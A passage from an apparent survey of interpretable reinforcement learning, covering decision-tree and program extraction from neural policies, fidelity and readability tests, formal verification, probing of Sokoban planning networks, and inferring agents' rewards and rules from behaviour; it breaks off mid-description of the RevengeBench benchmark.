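OMDT needs a complete list of states, with the reward and probability of every transition, and its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. SYMPOL, by Marton and colleagues, instead trains trees by trial and error, as others train networks. It stores a score and a threshold for every feature at every node. Each node tests the feature with the highest score, so the tree remains an ordinary decision tree throughout training. Rounding to a single feature and a yes-or-no answer leaves no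 useful gradient, so SYMPOL calculates the updates as if the rounding weren't there. A separate network estimates future reward during training, but the finished tree doesn't need it.

The table compares average rewards on five control tasks, where higher is better. The extracted trees come from DAgger-style imitation of the network.

| Task | Network | SYMPOL tree | Extracted tree |
|---|---|---|---|
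| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −75 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −57 | −150 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes across the paper's tasks, compared with 292 for these extracted trees. Direct training helped a lot on the pendulum, but neither kind of tree came close to the network's performance on the lunar lander.

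Marton and colleagues also used a tree to find a wrong rule. Their agent had learned to reach a goal in the corner of a grid while avoiding lava. The tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid the lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the tree got stuck, and so did the networks. After they retrained the agent with random positions, the new tree headed for the goal.

### Programs without a network to copy

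Several methods from 2026 write programs without imitating a network. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model receives the positions, sizes and speeds of the objects in a game and writes a controller in Python. It revises the controller after each game, using the score and a record of play. In Pong, one controller steered towards the ball's current position and lost by 8 points. The next version aimed for where the ball would be five steps later and won by 18. The search needed seven calls to the language model and about 25,000 steps of play.

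A language model's training data probably includes text about Pong, so the model isn't learning the game from scratch. Many revisions also made the controller worse. Across six Atari games, 72% of the episodes scored below the best controller so far, so the method has to keep the best one.

For simulated robots, the language model writes formulas for useful features, and a random search finds the weights that turn those features into movements. The half-cheetah controller scored 3,959, close to the 4,014 of VIPER's tree with 9,757 nodes. Scores on other robots can be misleading. The walking robot moved only about 3 metres in 1,000 steps, but it scored 1,389, far more than rival program-writing methods, because the reward also includes points for staying upright.

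*Code Evolution for Control* (2026) uses a language model to alter and recombine programs in an evolutionary search. Hu, Zhang and Baier search without a language model in *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026). Their programs schedule jobs on factory machines by choosing, at each moment, one of five standard rules, such as "shortest task first". One search changes the program's structure and another tunes its numbers. With 100 jobs and 20 machines, the resulting schedules were 1.02% longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.06% for a network that chose among the same rules and 8.31% for the best single rule. Each program came from a separate search on one scheduling problem, so these figures don't show that a program would work on a new one.

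*DiPRL* (2026) warns that when the best strategy needs loops, a programming language without them may lead to a readable but inferior program.

These methods are attractive for building a new controller, but they don't explain how a network already in use makes decisions. That still requires extracting a policy from the network or studying the network itself.

### Choosing the features

The tree and the network don't need the same inputs, so the tree can use ones that make its rules readable, such as the position of a ball instead of the brightness of one pixel. In Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues' network took the screen as input, while their tree used the position and motion of the ball and paddle. The network can still label the tree's states, as long as both inputs describe the same moment. But the tree leaves out how the network finds the ball, so it can't reveal mistakes in that step.

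A tree also can't use information that its features omit. Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest can't respond to its oxygen level if the features don't include it. In Ms. Pac-Man, a program that lists objects may omit the maze walls because it treats them as background.

Simple combinations of features can make a tree much smaller. One example is the rule "move up if the ball is above the paddle". If each test can use only one feature, the tree has to divide the paddle's height into bands and use a different threshold for the ball in each. With 16 bands, the tree needs 15 tests to find the band and another 16 to check the ball. A single test on the difference between the two heights replaces all 31.

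Kohler and colleagues allowed trees to test the difference between two features, and their trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. Trees limited to one feature per test performed much worse. The drawback is that allowing differences adds many possible tests. Seaquest has 172 features and therefore 14,706 differences, but removing features that never change reduces these to 54 features and 1,431 differences.

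Letting a network choose the features saves people from choosing them by hand, but the resulting rules may be meaningless to a reader. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, compress each Ms. Pac-Man screen into 16 numbers and build a tree on them. The tree's first test is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. A reader can follow the tree to an action, but can't tell what this test has to do with ghosts or pellets without knowing what feature 12 represents.

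Named features can also mislead. One of the six tests in Kohler and colleagues' Pong program used the height of the opponent's paddle, which almost always matches the height of the ball. After they replaced it with the ball's height, the program coped with an opponent that stood still after returning the ball. It is unclear whether the network itself relied on the paddle, because a tree learner may pick either of two nearly identical features, regardless of which one the network uses.

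Kohler and colleagues also extracted a tree from a rule that a person had written for fertilising maize, so they knew the right answer. The rule applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The tree reproduced every action, and an agricultural expert found its choice of features sensible. But one of its tests is whether a nitrogen reading minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. If the reading is the total applied so far, as seems likely from the numbers, the difference first falls below that threshold on day 45 for a total of 27 and on day 80 for a total of 62, when it reaches −18. The same test therefore identifies both dates by coincidence, and a reader would struggle to recover the original schedule from it.

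## Checking that an extracted policy is accurate, readable and safe

As the fertiliser tree shows, an extracted policy can pass one check and fail another, so its accuracy, readability and safety each need a separate test.

### Return and fidelity

Accuracy has two parts. Return is the total reward that the copy earns when it is in control. Fidelity is the share of states in which the copy chooses the same action as the network. Because fidelity depends on whose states one uses, a full check gives three numbers:

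1. Let the network act, and count how often the copy would have chosen the same action.
2. Let the copy act from the same starting states, and count how often the network would have chosen the same action.
3. Compare the total rewards from the two sets of runs.

The table gives these numbers for two copies on the toy track and two in the corridor where the expert walks left to a door. On the track, suppose holding the wheel one degree off straight has the same effect as holding it straight.

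| Copy | Fidelity on the expert's states | Fidelity on the copy's own states | Copy's result | Expert's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track: always straight | 99% | 68% | Penalty of 322 | Penalty of 10 |
| Track: one degree left at the centre, inwards at the edge | 1% | 1% | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 10 |
| Corridor: always left | 89% | 90% | Prize of 0 | Prize of 30 |
| Corridor: always right | 0% | 10% | Prize of 29.5 | Prize of 30 |

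In each pair, the copy with the higher fidelity gets the worse result. Fidelity can also be high on the states the copy visits and low on the states the network visits. A copy that gets its kart stuck against a barrier early in the lap may choose the same actions as the network for the rest of the run, if the network would also keep accelerating there, but it never reaches the later bends.

Fidelity can be high because the task is repetitive, as with the 99% for always steering straight. Measuring agreement separately for each action and then averaging lowers this to 50%, since the copy agrees with the expert 100% of the time when the expert steers straight and 0% when the expert steers inwards. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, copied networks that play games from images. In an extreme case, one of their Ms. Pac-Man networks used a single action throughout the recorded runs. A copy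 that always gives that action would have perfect fidelity on those runs, though there would be almost no behaviour to explain.

Qian and colleagues compared three kinds of copy on fidelity and return, training each on states from 1,000 of the network's own runs to keep it close to what the network actually does. Decision trees generally did best and linear regression was usually the weakest. But this training method is behaviour cloning, so it offers no assurance about how a copy behaves in states it reaches through its own mistakes. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) extracted about 40,000 trees, linear formulas and small networks from trained networks. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, copies trained by behaviour cloning got lower returns than copies trained with DAgger.

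A high return is equally weak evidence of fidelity. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026), a tree extracted from a lunar-lander network averaged 233 points, while the network averaged 149. The tree may have scored higher because the network had overfitted, but the two can hardly have chosen the same actions throughout. For the half-cheetah robot, the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898.

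When the best of many copies is selected, its score is partly due to luck, so Kohler and colleagues ran each winner for another 100 episodes before reporting its return. Disagreements between the copy and the network also need careful interpretation, because the network may never have been trained on states that only the copy reaches. The network's action in those states may be no better than a guess, so a copy that fails to match it hasn't necessarily missed a rule.

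### Whether a person can follow the policy

A policy is simulatable if a person can work through it by hand and get its action in reasonable time. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes the size of the whole model from the amount of calculation needed for a single output. A large tree may need only a few tests to reach an action, because each state follows one path. Lipton adds that "reasonable" is subjective, and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

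VIPER's tree for playing Atari Pong perfectly has 769 nodes, 385 of which are endpoints. If the tree were perfectly balanced, each path would have eight or nine tests, and a reader could find the action for one moment of the game in about a minute. Reading the whole policy would mean reading 385 rules with about 3,300 conditions in total. To find out when the paddle moves up, the reader would have to collect every endpoint marked "up" and work out what they have in common. In their 2024 work on tree programs, Kohler and colleagues object that although VIPER's trees always provide the rule behind any single action, people can't do the calculations of a deep tree themselves.

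Small policies can be hard to understand too. One of the linear policies that Kohler and colleagues extracted drives the underpowered car in MountainCar. It calculates three scores from the car's position p and velocity v, and chooses the action with the highest score:

- Push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- Don't push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- Push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At p = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right. If it is rolling left instead, with v = −0.01, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. Anyone with a calculator can simulate this policy, but they have to try several values to see that the strategy is to push roughly in the direction the car is already moving.

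Studies with people are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues use measurements that a computer can make. The time a policy takes to choose an action stands in for the effort of simulating one decision, and the policy's size in bytes for the effort of reading all of it. They first rewrite each policy as plain Python with every operation spelled out, as in the three formulas above. Without this step, policies of the same type took about the same time whatever their size.

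When readability was measured by running time, trees were more readable than networks, which agrees with earlier user studies. When it was measured by size, a network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between readability and return was a small network for the lunar lander and a tree for Pong. None of the copies solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180 readings. These measurements don't capture some of what makes a policy hard for people to read. A processor multiplies two long decimals almost as quickly as it compares them, and its running time is the same whether an input is called "height of the ball" or "feature 12".

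### Tests with people

In a timed test, people receive a policy and a few states and predict the policy's action in each state. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one with 15 participants. Each participant received three policies for balancing a pole (a decision tree, a list of rules and a simple network), with five states for each. The researchers timed the answers and asked how readable and usable each policy seemed.

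In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), the time people took to simulate a model increased strongly with the number of operations, and some needed more than 30 minutes for a neural network. They answered "what if" questions much faster than they simulated a whole model, which suggests that they could reason about a change without redoing the full calculation.

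*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports a similar test with driving policies that choose an acceleration and a lane change. People predicted a tree's outputs more accurately than a network's. They also worked faster with the tree and rated it more interpretable, whether it appeared as a diagram or a paragraph of text.

The best format depends on the reader and may not be the one people prefer. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compared a tree, a program and two text descriptions in a study with 231 people. Overall, the tree helped people predict the agent's actions better than either text did, although they preferred using the text. But participants with little computer science experience predicted the actions better with one of the texts than with the tree.

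Ratings alone are therefore weak evidence of readability. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate policies for Pong, including one of their 2024 tree programs. The program received the highest ratings for how easily a reader could see which inputs mattered, how the policy used them and whether it acted for the right reasons. These ratings don't show that the practitioners would have predicted its actions correctly, or that other people would find it readable. Qian and colleagues tested readability more directly by having participants work out actions from an extracted policy. They also asked participants to rate their trust after watching clips of the network and the copy playing, but those ratings may reflect how sensible the play looks.

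A correct prediction doesn't prove understanding, as the earlier Ms. Pac-Man tree with its unnamed features showed. Qian and colleagues use a language model to describe their policies in plain words, which may help, but Kohler and colleagues warn that such descriptions may draw on the language model's prior knowledge of the game. One could check for this by changing a rule in the policy and seeing whether the description changes too.

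### Pruning a tree without losing return

If a tree is too large to read, the obvious remedy is to cut it down and test what remains. Ringer and Tokic start from trees with up to 1,024 endpoints and compare three ways of pruning them. Two look only at the depth of the tree or at how mixed the actions are at each node. The third also uses the tree's behaviour:

1. Run the tree and count how often it passes through each node.
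2. Remove a batch of the least used nodes, and merge neighbouring endpoints that have the same action.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its average return.
4. Keep the edit if the return is high enough. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
5. Stop when no further removal passes.

This method did best on most tasks, and it records every accepted edit and its effect on the return. The return test matters because a rarely used branch may be essential, like the one that steers inwards at the edge of the toy track. But the return test only protects branches that are used in the test runs.

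For each edit, the lowest acceptable return is

R_min = min(max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), Γ).

R_prev is the return before the edit, Δ is the largest loss allowed in one edit, Φ is the lowest return allowed at any point, and Γ is the original return minus Δ. Suppose the original tree scores 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160, which makes Γ 190. The return after the first edit must be at least 190. If it is 191, the return after the next edit must be at least 181, so small losses can add up, but the return can never fall below 160. If an evaluation gives 230 by chance, the minimum for the next edit is still only 190.

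Ringer and Tokic call this a non-inferiority test, but their rule only compares an average with a threshold. The statistical test of that name requires the data to rule out a loss larger than the margin after allowing for chance. This difference matters a lot when returns vary. Suppose that returns have a standard deviation of 100, the margin is 10, and the smaller tree is as good as the larger one. A standard test at the 5% level would need about 1,200 runs of each tree to have an 80% chance of showing that any loss is within the margin.

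Their results for a lunar lander with continuous controls show how uneven the scores can be:

| Endpoints | Average return | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 endpoints is far easier to read than the original and still scores above 200, the usual threshold for solving this task. It also scores 68 points higher than a tree more than three times its size, yet removing one more endpoint lowers the score by 38. Pruning may have improved the score by removing branches that overfitted the training data, as the researchers suggest for similar gains elsewhere. Chance may also explain these differences, especially since the method tries many edits and each one may pass by luck.

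The method tests return but not fidelity, so a series of harmless edits can make the tree behave less and less like the network. This is fine for someone who wants a small, competent controller, but anyone who wants to know how the network decides needs to measure fidelity again after pruning. Ringer and Tokic measured readability by the number of endpoints and did not test the trees with people.

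### Proving that the tree is safe

A decision tree divides the possible states into regions using simple tests, which makes it suitable for automated proof. Bastani and colleagues verified several properties of VIPER's trees.

The first property was robustness to small changes in the input. A tree is ε-robust in a state if its action stays the same when every reading changes by at most ε. To find the largest such ε, an algorithm calculates the smallest change that would lead to each endpoint with a different action. The tests on the path to an endpoint are linear inequalities, so each calculation is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The smallest of these changes is the tree's robustness in that state.

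Suppose a kart's tree steers inwards if the kart is less than 1 metre from the edge and moving faster than 10 metres per second, and otherwise steers straight. At 1.3 metres from the edge and 9.9 metres per second, the distance has to fall by 0.3 and the speed has to rise by 0.1 before the action changes. The tree's robustness is the larger of these changes, 0.3. This result depends on the units, because the calculation treats a metre and a metre per second alike.

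Bastani and colleagues calculated the robustness of the 769-node Pong tree in five random states. Each calculation took under 3 seconds, and the results ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. They then used Reluplex, a program that verifies neural networks, on a network in the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds in four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Its answers were also less precise, to within 0.1 instead of 0.00001 for the tree.

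The researchers trained this network separately on the tree's seven readings, because the network that VIPER had copied took images as input. The comparison therefore indicates how hard each kind of policy is to verify. Kohler and colleagues object that even this is hard to judge, because the two verification programs are so different. Robustness is also a limited kind of safety, since a policy that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust but loses every game.

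### The losing start in toy Pong

Proving that a policy never loses requires a model of the game, which the researchers did not have for Atari Pong. So they wrote a simpler version in which a ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, with a paddle at the bottom and a wall in place of the opponent. VIPER's tree for this game got the maximum score in 50 test runs.

The proof has to cover infinitely many starting states and a game of any length. It works as follows:

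1. Suppose that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen. Its vertical speed is at least 1, so it can travel down and back up within 40 steps.
2. If the ball always returns to the upper half within 40 steps, the same argument applies again from there, so the player never loses.
3. Within each region of states, the next state is a linear function of the present one. The motion of the ball and the choices of the tree can therefore be written as a set of linear equations and inequalities.
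4. A solver called Z3 searches for a start that satisfies all of them but from which the ball does not return. If no such start exists, the tree never loses.

Z3 found that if the ball started near the side of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The researchers used this case to find a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action, and they added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle one unit longer also solved the problem without any change to the tree. Each proof took less than 5 seconds.

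In a footnote, Bastani and colleagues note that the original network did not lose from this start. The extraction had introduced the fault, and 50 perfect games had not revealed it. They had no way of knowing whether the network lost from some other start. The proof for the repaired tree doesn't rule that out, because the network may choose a different action in any state where nobody has compared the two. The proof protects users only if the repaired tree is the policy that plays.

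The protection a proof gives also depends on the model of the environment and the property being proved. The toy game has no friction, and its ball bounces perfectly. For the three-node cart-pole tree, the solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps, from starts close to upright, and with a simplified linear model of the motion.

A cart-pole policy is stable if it makes the cart and pole settle at the target position. Another experiment shows that a perfect return doesn't guarantee this. A tree and its network both earned the maximum reward for keeping the pole up, but neither was stable. Bastani and colleagues therefore extracted a tree from a different expert, a planner from control theory. They proved this tree stable by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the target and falls over time from every other point in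 a region around it. The proof took 3.9 seconds and covered every starting state with all four readings within 0.03 of the target.

Someone still has to decide what to prove, and Kohler and colleagues note that nobody has a general way to write a set of questions that covers every risk. Their example of such a question is whether a lunar lander near the ground could ever push itself downwards. When they generated 500 random questions per task for small neural networks, the time needed to answer them grew exponentially with network size, so keeping a policy small helps with verification even when it isn't a tree.

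A readable policy also makes some faults easy to repair. In Seaquest, the reward doesn't encourage the agent to bring rescued divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line to their extracted program that sends the submarine up once it has collected a diver. The share of runs in which the program saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. Such an edit deliberately makes the program differ from the network, and any earlier proof about the program has to be repeated.

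### Whether the network uses the same rules

A copy that matched the network's actions in every state could still compute them differently. To learn which calculation the network uses, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They usually combine probes with interventions. A probe is a simple model, trained separately to predict a particular piece of information from the activations. In an intervention, researchers change the activations and test whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

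Probing and intervention are both necessary because a network may contain information that it doesn't use. Even if a probe can read the height of the opponent's paddle from a Pong network, the network may still be choosing its moves based on the ball. Changing the network's representation of the paddle's position, while leaving its representation of the ball unchanged, would help show whether the paddle's position affects its moves.

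Some of the most detailed work of this kind concerns Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks in these studies learned by trial and error and had no built-in model of the game. Their memory is arranged like the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and they update it several times before each move. They solve more levels when given extra time before the first move, which suggests that they plan but doesn't prove it.

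Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to answer two questions about each square:

- Will the player step onto this square later, and if so, from which direction?
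- Will the player push a box off this square later, and if so, in which direction?

Each probe took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Because a probe might be able to infer the answer from the positions of the boxes, they also trained probes on the board alone for comparison. The probes using the network's stored numbers did far better. Their predictions also improved when the network had extra time to compute, as one would expect if it were refining a plan.

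For the intervention, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They altered its memory so that the squares on the short route read "never", and the first square of the long route read as part of the plan. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of a similar size taken from untrained probes. The success rates were as follows:

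| Layer | Player's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls' results varied widely, but they succeeded surprisingly often, so disturbing the memory is sometimes enough to make the player take the longer route. The trained probes still did much better. The test covered 200 levels for each kind of route, but these were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, which the researchers had made for the test.

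### Information that a network contains but hardly uses

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on standard difficult levels, with about 24,000 interventions. The F1 score in the table measures how well a probe predicts, and 100 is perfect. The last column gives the share of interventions that changed the action as intended.

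| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Action changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted well but had almost no influence on the action. Its predictions alone would suggest that the network chooses its moves by first choosing a box. The probe for box directions had a much larger effect. Some of its interventions failed because the requested push would have ruined the level. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted any of the three alternative directions as a success.

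The same study explains why the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which looks puzzling because every step loses points. The circling apparently gives the network time to plan. When it began to circle, its plan was less accurate than at similar times in other games, with an F1 score of 51 compared with 68, and the plan improved faster while the network circled. When the researchers made the network wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

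A decision tree extracted from this network would copy the circles without showing their purpose. If the tree's only input were the board, it would circle forever, because the board is the same at the end of a circle as at the start and the tree would output the same moves again. The network can stop because its memory has changed.

### From reading a plan to explaining how it forms

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went further in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and examined how the network builds its plan. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 and found 59 that represent the future paths of boxes or the player. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

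They tested this by erasing what channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Because the first group was larger, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which still reduced it by 41.3%. Directly changing the box channels redirected the player in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than with the earlier probe. For the player's own direction, the rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. The researchers conclude that the probes had given some weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

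The network's weights show that each update extends a path by a few squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it. When two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. In 2024 the team had found little evidence that the network compares alternative plans, so a probe's failure to find this mechanism did not mean it was absent.

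This account can predict behaviour that the obvious rule, "take the shortest path", would get wrong. The network doesn't appear to store the length of a path. It usually takes the shorter of two paths because that one connects a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose the longer of two paths. They also multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend paths, after which a network trained on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 level.

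We learn more about decision logic from such results than from any fidelity score, but they took a great deal of work on a favourable case. The network is small, with about 1.3 million parameters, and its memory has the same layout as the board, so researchers knew where to look. They still could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. The main findings held for four other networks of the same design, but Bush and colleagues note that it is unknown whether agents in general learn to plan. Interventions can also give misleading results if they push the activations into combinations that never occur naturally. In the 2024 study, strong interventions sometimes made the player act at random.

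None of these studies tested whether the rules of an extracted tree match the network's own calculation. A simple version of that test is possible without access to the activations. For the Pong program that relied on the opponent's paddle, one could move the paddle on the screen, leave the ball in place, and record whether the network changes its action. One would have to change the activations only when a rule depends on something that isn't on the screen, such as the route a Sokoban player is about to take.

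## Inferring an agent's rules when only its behaviour can be seen

A company that wants to predict a rival's trading program can't read the program's code or inspect its activations. It also can't put the program in a chosen state and observe its action, as policy extraction requires. The company has only a record of what the program did, and perhaps some influence over the situations the program encounters next.

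Many policies can match the same record of an agent's behaviour. If an agent has four possible actions and the record covers all but ten of the states it could meet, 4^10 policies, about a million, match the record perfectly. To narrow these to one, an observer has to make assumptions about the agent or collect more observations.

### Inferring a reward

One such assumption is that the agent is pursuing a reward, which inverse reinforcement learning then tries to recover.

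*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Oh, derives the condition these functions must satisfy when the reward depends only on the state. In every state, the agent's action must lead to at least as much expected future reward as any other action.

On the toy track, the only real choice comes at the edge, where the expert steers inwards. Let V be the expected future reward from a state when the expert drives. Steering inwards always leads to the centre, while steering straight leads there only 2% of the time, so the condition is

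V(centre) ≥ 0.02 V(centre) + 0.98 V(edge),

which simplifies to V(centre) ≥ V(edge). If each later reward counts γ times as much as the one before, then

V(centre) − V(edge) = (R(centre) − R(edge)) / (1 + 0.01γ).

The expert's driving is therefore optimal for every reward function that scores the centre at least as high as the edge. A penalty of 1 for each step at the edge fits, as do a penalty of 1,000 and a reward of zero everywhere. Even an observer who knew the policy perfectly could learn at most which state the driver prefers, not how strongly.

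The paper's remedy is to use linear programming to choose the reward that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this method gives the centre a reward of 1 and the edge a reward of −1. It excludes the zero reward, but the strength of the preference comes from the selection rule and the limits, not from the driver.

Observing an agent in new conditions provides better evidence of its rules. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents whose choices are partly random in a particular way, and showed that observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors (γ in the formula above), can resolve much of the ambiguity. For instance, if a driver must choose between a short road along the edge and a longer one through the centre, the length of the detour they accept indicates how much they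 dislike the edge.

Recovering an agent's reward function matters little if the goal is only to match its performance. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function.

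### What the method assumes about the agent

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the three most common models. In one, the agent acts optimally. In the other two, it acts with some randomness but favours better actions.

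Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward that the action leads to and β measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. If a driver at the edge of the road steers inwards 90% of the time and straight 10% of the time, then β times the difference in Q is ln 9, or about 2.2. The difference could be 2.2 for a driver with β = 1, or 22 for a careless one with β = 0.1, so we can't tell from the record whether the driver has a weak preference or poor control.

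A wrong behavioural model can reverse the inferred preference. If the steering jams and the car always goes straight, a method that assumes optimal driving will conclude that the driver likes the edge at least as much as the centre.

Skalse and Abate point out that most methods for inferring rewards from behaviour assume that an agent is indifferent to risk and discounts the future at a constant rate, whereas people are often sensitive to risk and discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors.

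Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning the behavioural model and the reward from the same record always allows unsatisfactory solutions if the learning algorithm prefers simple explanations. For example, a driver who wants to be at the centre and always picks the best action steers exactly like one who wants to be at the edge and always picks the worst.

### Programs as models of other agents

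Jha and colleagues skip the goal and look for a program that produces the behaviour directly. Their method, ROTE, works as follows:

1. Give a language model a record of what the agent saw and did, and ask it for many short Python programs that could explain the record.
2. Score each program. If it predicts the action that the agent took, multiply its score by 1 − ε, where ε allows for some noise. If not, multiply by ε divided by the number of other actions.
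3. Multiply by a prior probability that favours shorter programs.
4. Run the best programs in the agent's current state, and combine their predictions in proportion to their scores.

With six possible actions and ε = 0.05, a correct prediction multiplies the score by 0.95 and a wrong one by 0.01, so one extra mistake makes a program 95 times less likely. But the warning-board rule and the bend rule fit the record equally well, so the method would favour whichever is shorter to write.

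The researchers tested ROTE in a grid world where agents follow scripts such as "patrol clockwise" or "move all pink blocks to the corner". It predicted the actions of ten scripted agents more accurately than behaviour cloning, than a method that infers goals and beliefs, and than a language model that predicted actions without writing programs. They also asked ten people to act out the scripts. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a performance and predicted the next five. ROTE was about as accurate as these observers overall. It did better on repetitive patterns such as moving in an L-shape, but worse on patrols and on tasks with a goal.

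These people were acting out scripts that the researchers had written, so the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary behaviour is script-like. Programs written as a strict list of states and transitions were adequate for scripted agents, but looser code predicted people better. The strict form also did significantly worse in a household simulator where language models controlled the agents.

Programs inferred from an agent's actions in one grid also predicted its actions in a new grid, less accurately than in the original but still more accurately than the other methods did. Predicting actions in a new grid is better evidence that a program has captured something general than fitting the original record well. However, Jha and colleagues measured only how well the programs predicted actions, and leave open whether the programs resemble how people think about one another.

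### Learning costs and rules together

An expert may have both a goal and habits that override it. The method of Holani and colleagues allows for this by combining costs with bonuses for following rules. To find both, it measures how far each recorded plan falls short of the best possible plan under the current guess. A computer then alternates between two steps:

1. Choose the costs and bonuses that minimise the total shortfall, compared with the alternative plans found so far.
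2. Find the best plan under these values in each recorded situation. If it beats the plan that the expert chose, add it to the list of alternatives.

If all penalties and bonuses were zero, every plan would be equally good, which is the zero-reward problem again. The method therefore has to restrict the values it allows.

A simulation tested whether a method for inferring rules from behaviour could find a known rule. The simulated planner maximised financial return but never made more than five products in one factory. The method was given every possible limit from one product to 15. After 500 examples, it gave a large weight to the limit of five in all three factories, and its predictions were off by less than 0.5% of the planning time. Leaving out the rules distorted the inferred goal, and the method gave equal weight to return and to two irrelevant aims.

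They then applied the method to delivery routes that Amazon drivers had taken, using about 6,100 for training and 3,100 for testing. The addresses belonged to zones with codes such as P-12.3C. Under the candidate rules, drivers finish a group of zones with similar codes before they move on. The score measures how much a predicted route differs from the real one, so lower is better.

| Model of the driver | Score |
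|---|---|
| Minimises distance between zones | 0.0633 |
| Follows two grouping rules as well | 0.0573 |
| Has a learned cost for every pair of zones, but no rules | 0.0571 |
| Has both rules and learned costs | 0.0533 |

Two readable rules improved the predictions about as much as a large table of learned costs did. The model without rules moved between the larger groups of zones 24% to 32% more often than the drivers did, while the model with rules came within 4% of the drivers' number.

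The drivers' reasons remain uncertain, because the same routes could result from how a depot loads its vans. The method also can't discover a rule that the analyst hasn't listed. ROTE uses a language model to generate the candidate programs, which saves work, but it still can't find the right program if the model doesn't generate it.

### RevengeBench

RevengeBench, by Rahmani and colleagues, is a larger test of recovering programs from behaviour. It has 75 hidden programs that play five games: BattleSnake, in which a snake moves around a board looking for food; Halite, a contest for territory; RoboCode, a battle between robot tanks; RobotRumble, a battle between teams of robots; and poker. Language models had written the programs for an earlier competition, and the researchers picked the 15 strongest of 40 candidates in each game. The programs range from 29 to 443 lines of code.

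The learner is also a language model. It starts with a simple working program and has five rounds to turn it into a copy of the hidden one. Each round works as follows:

1. The hidden program plays 20 opponents, and the learner receives the records.
2. The learner also receives a list of the states in which its current program would have acted differently.
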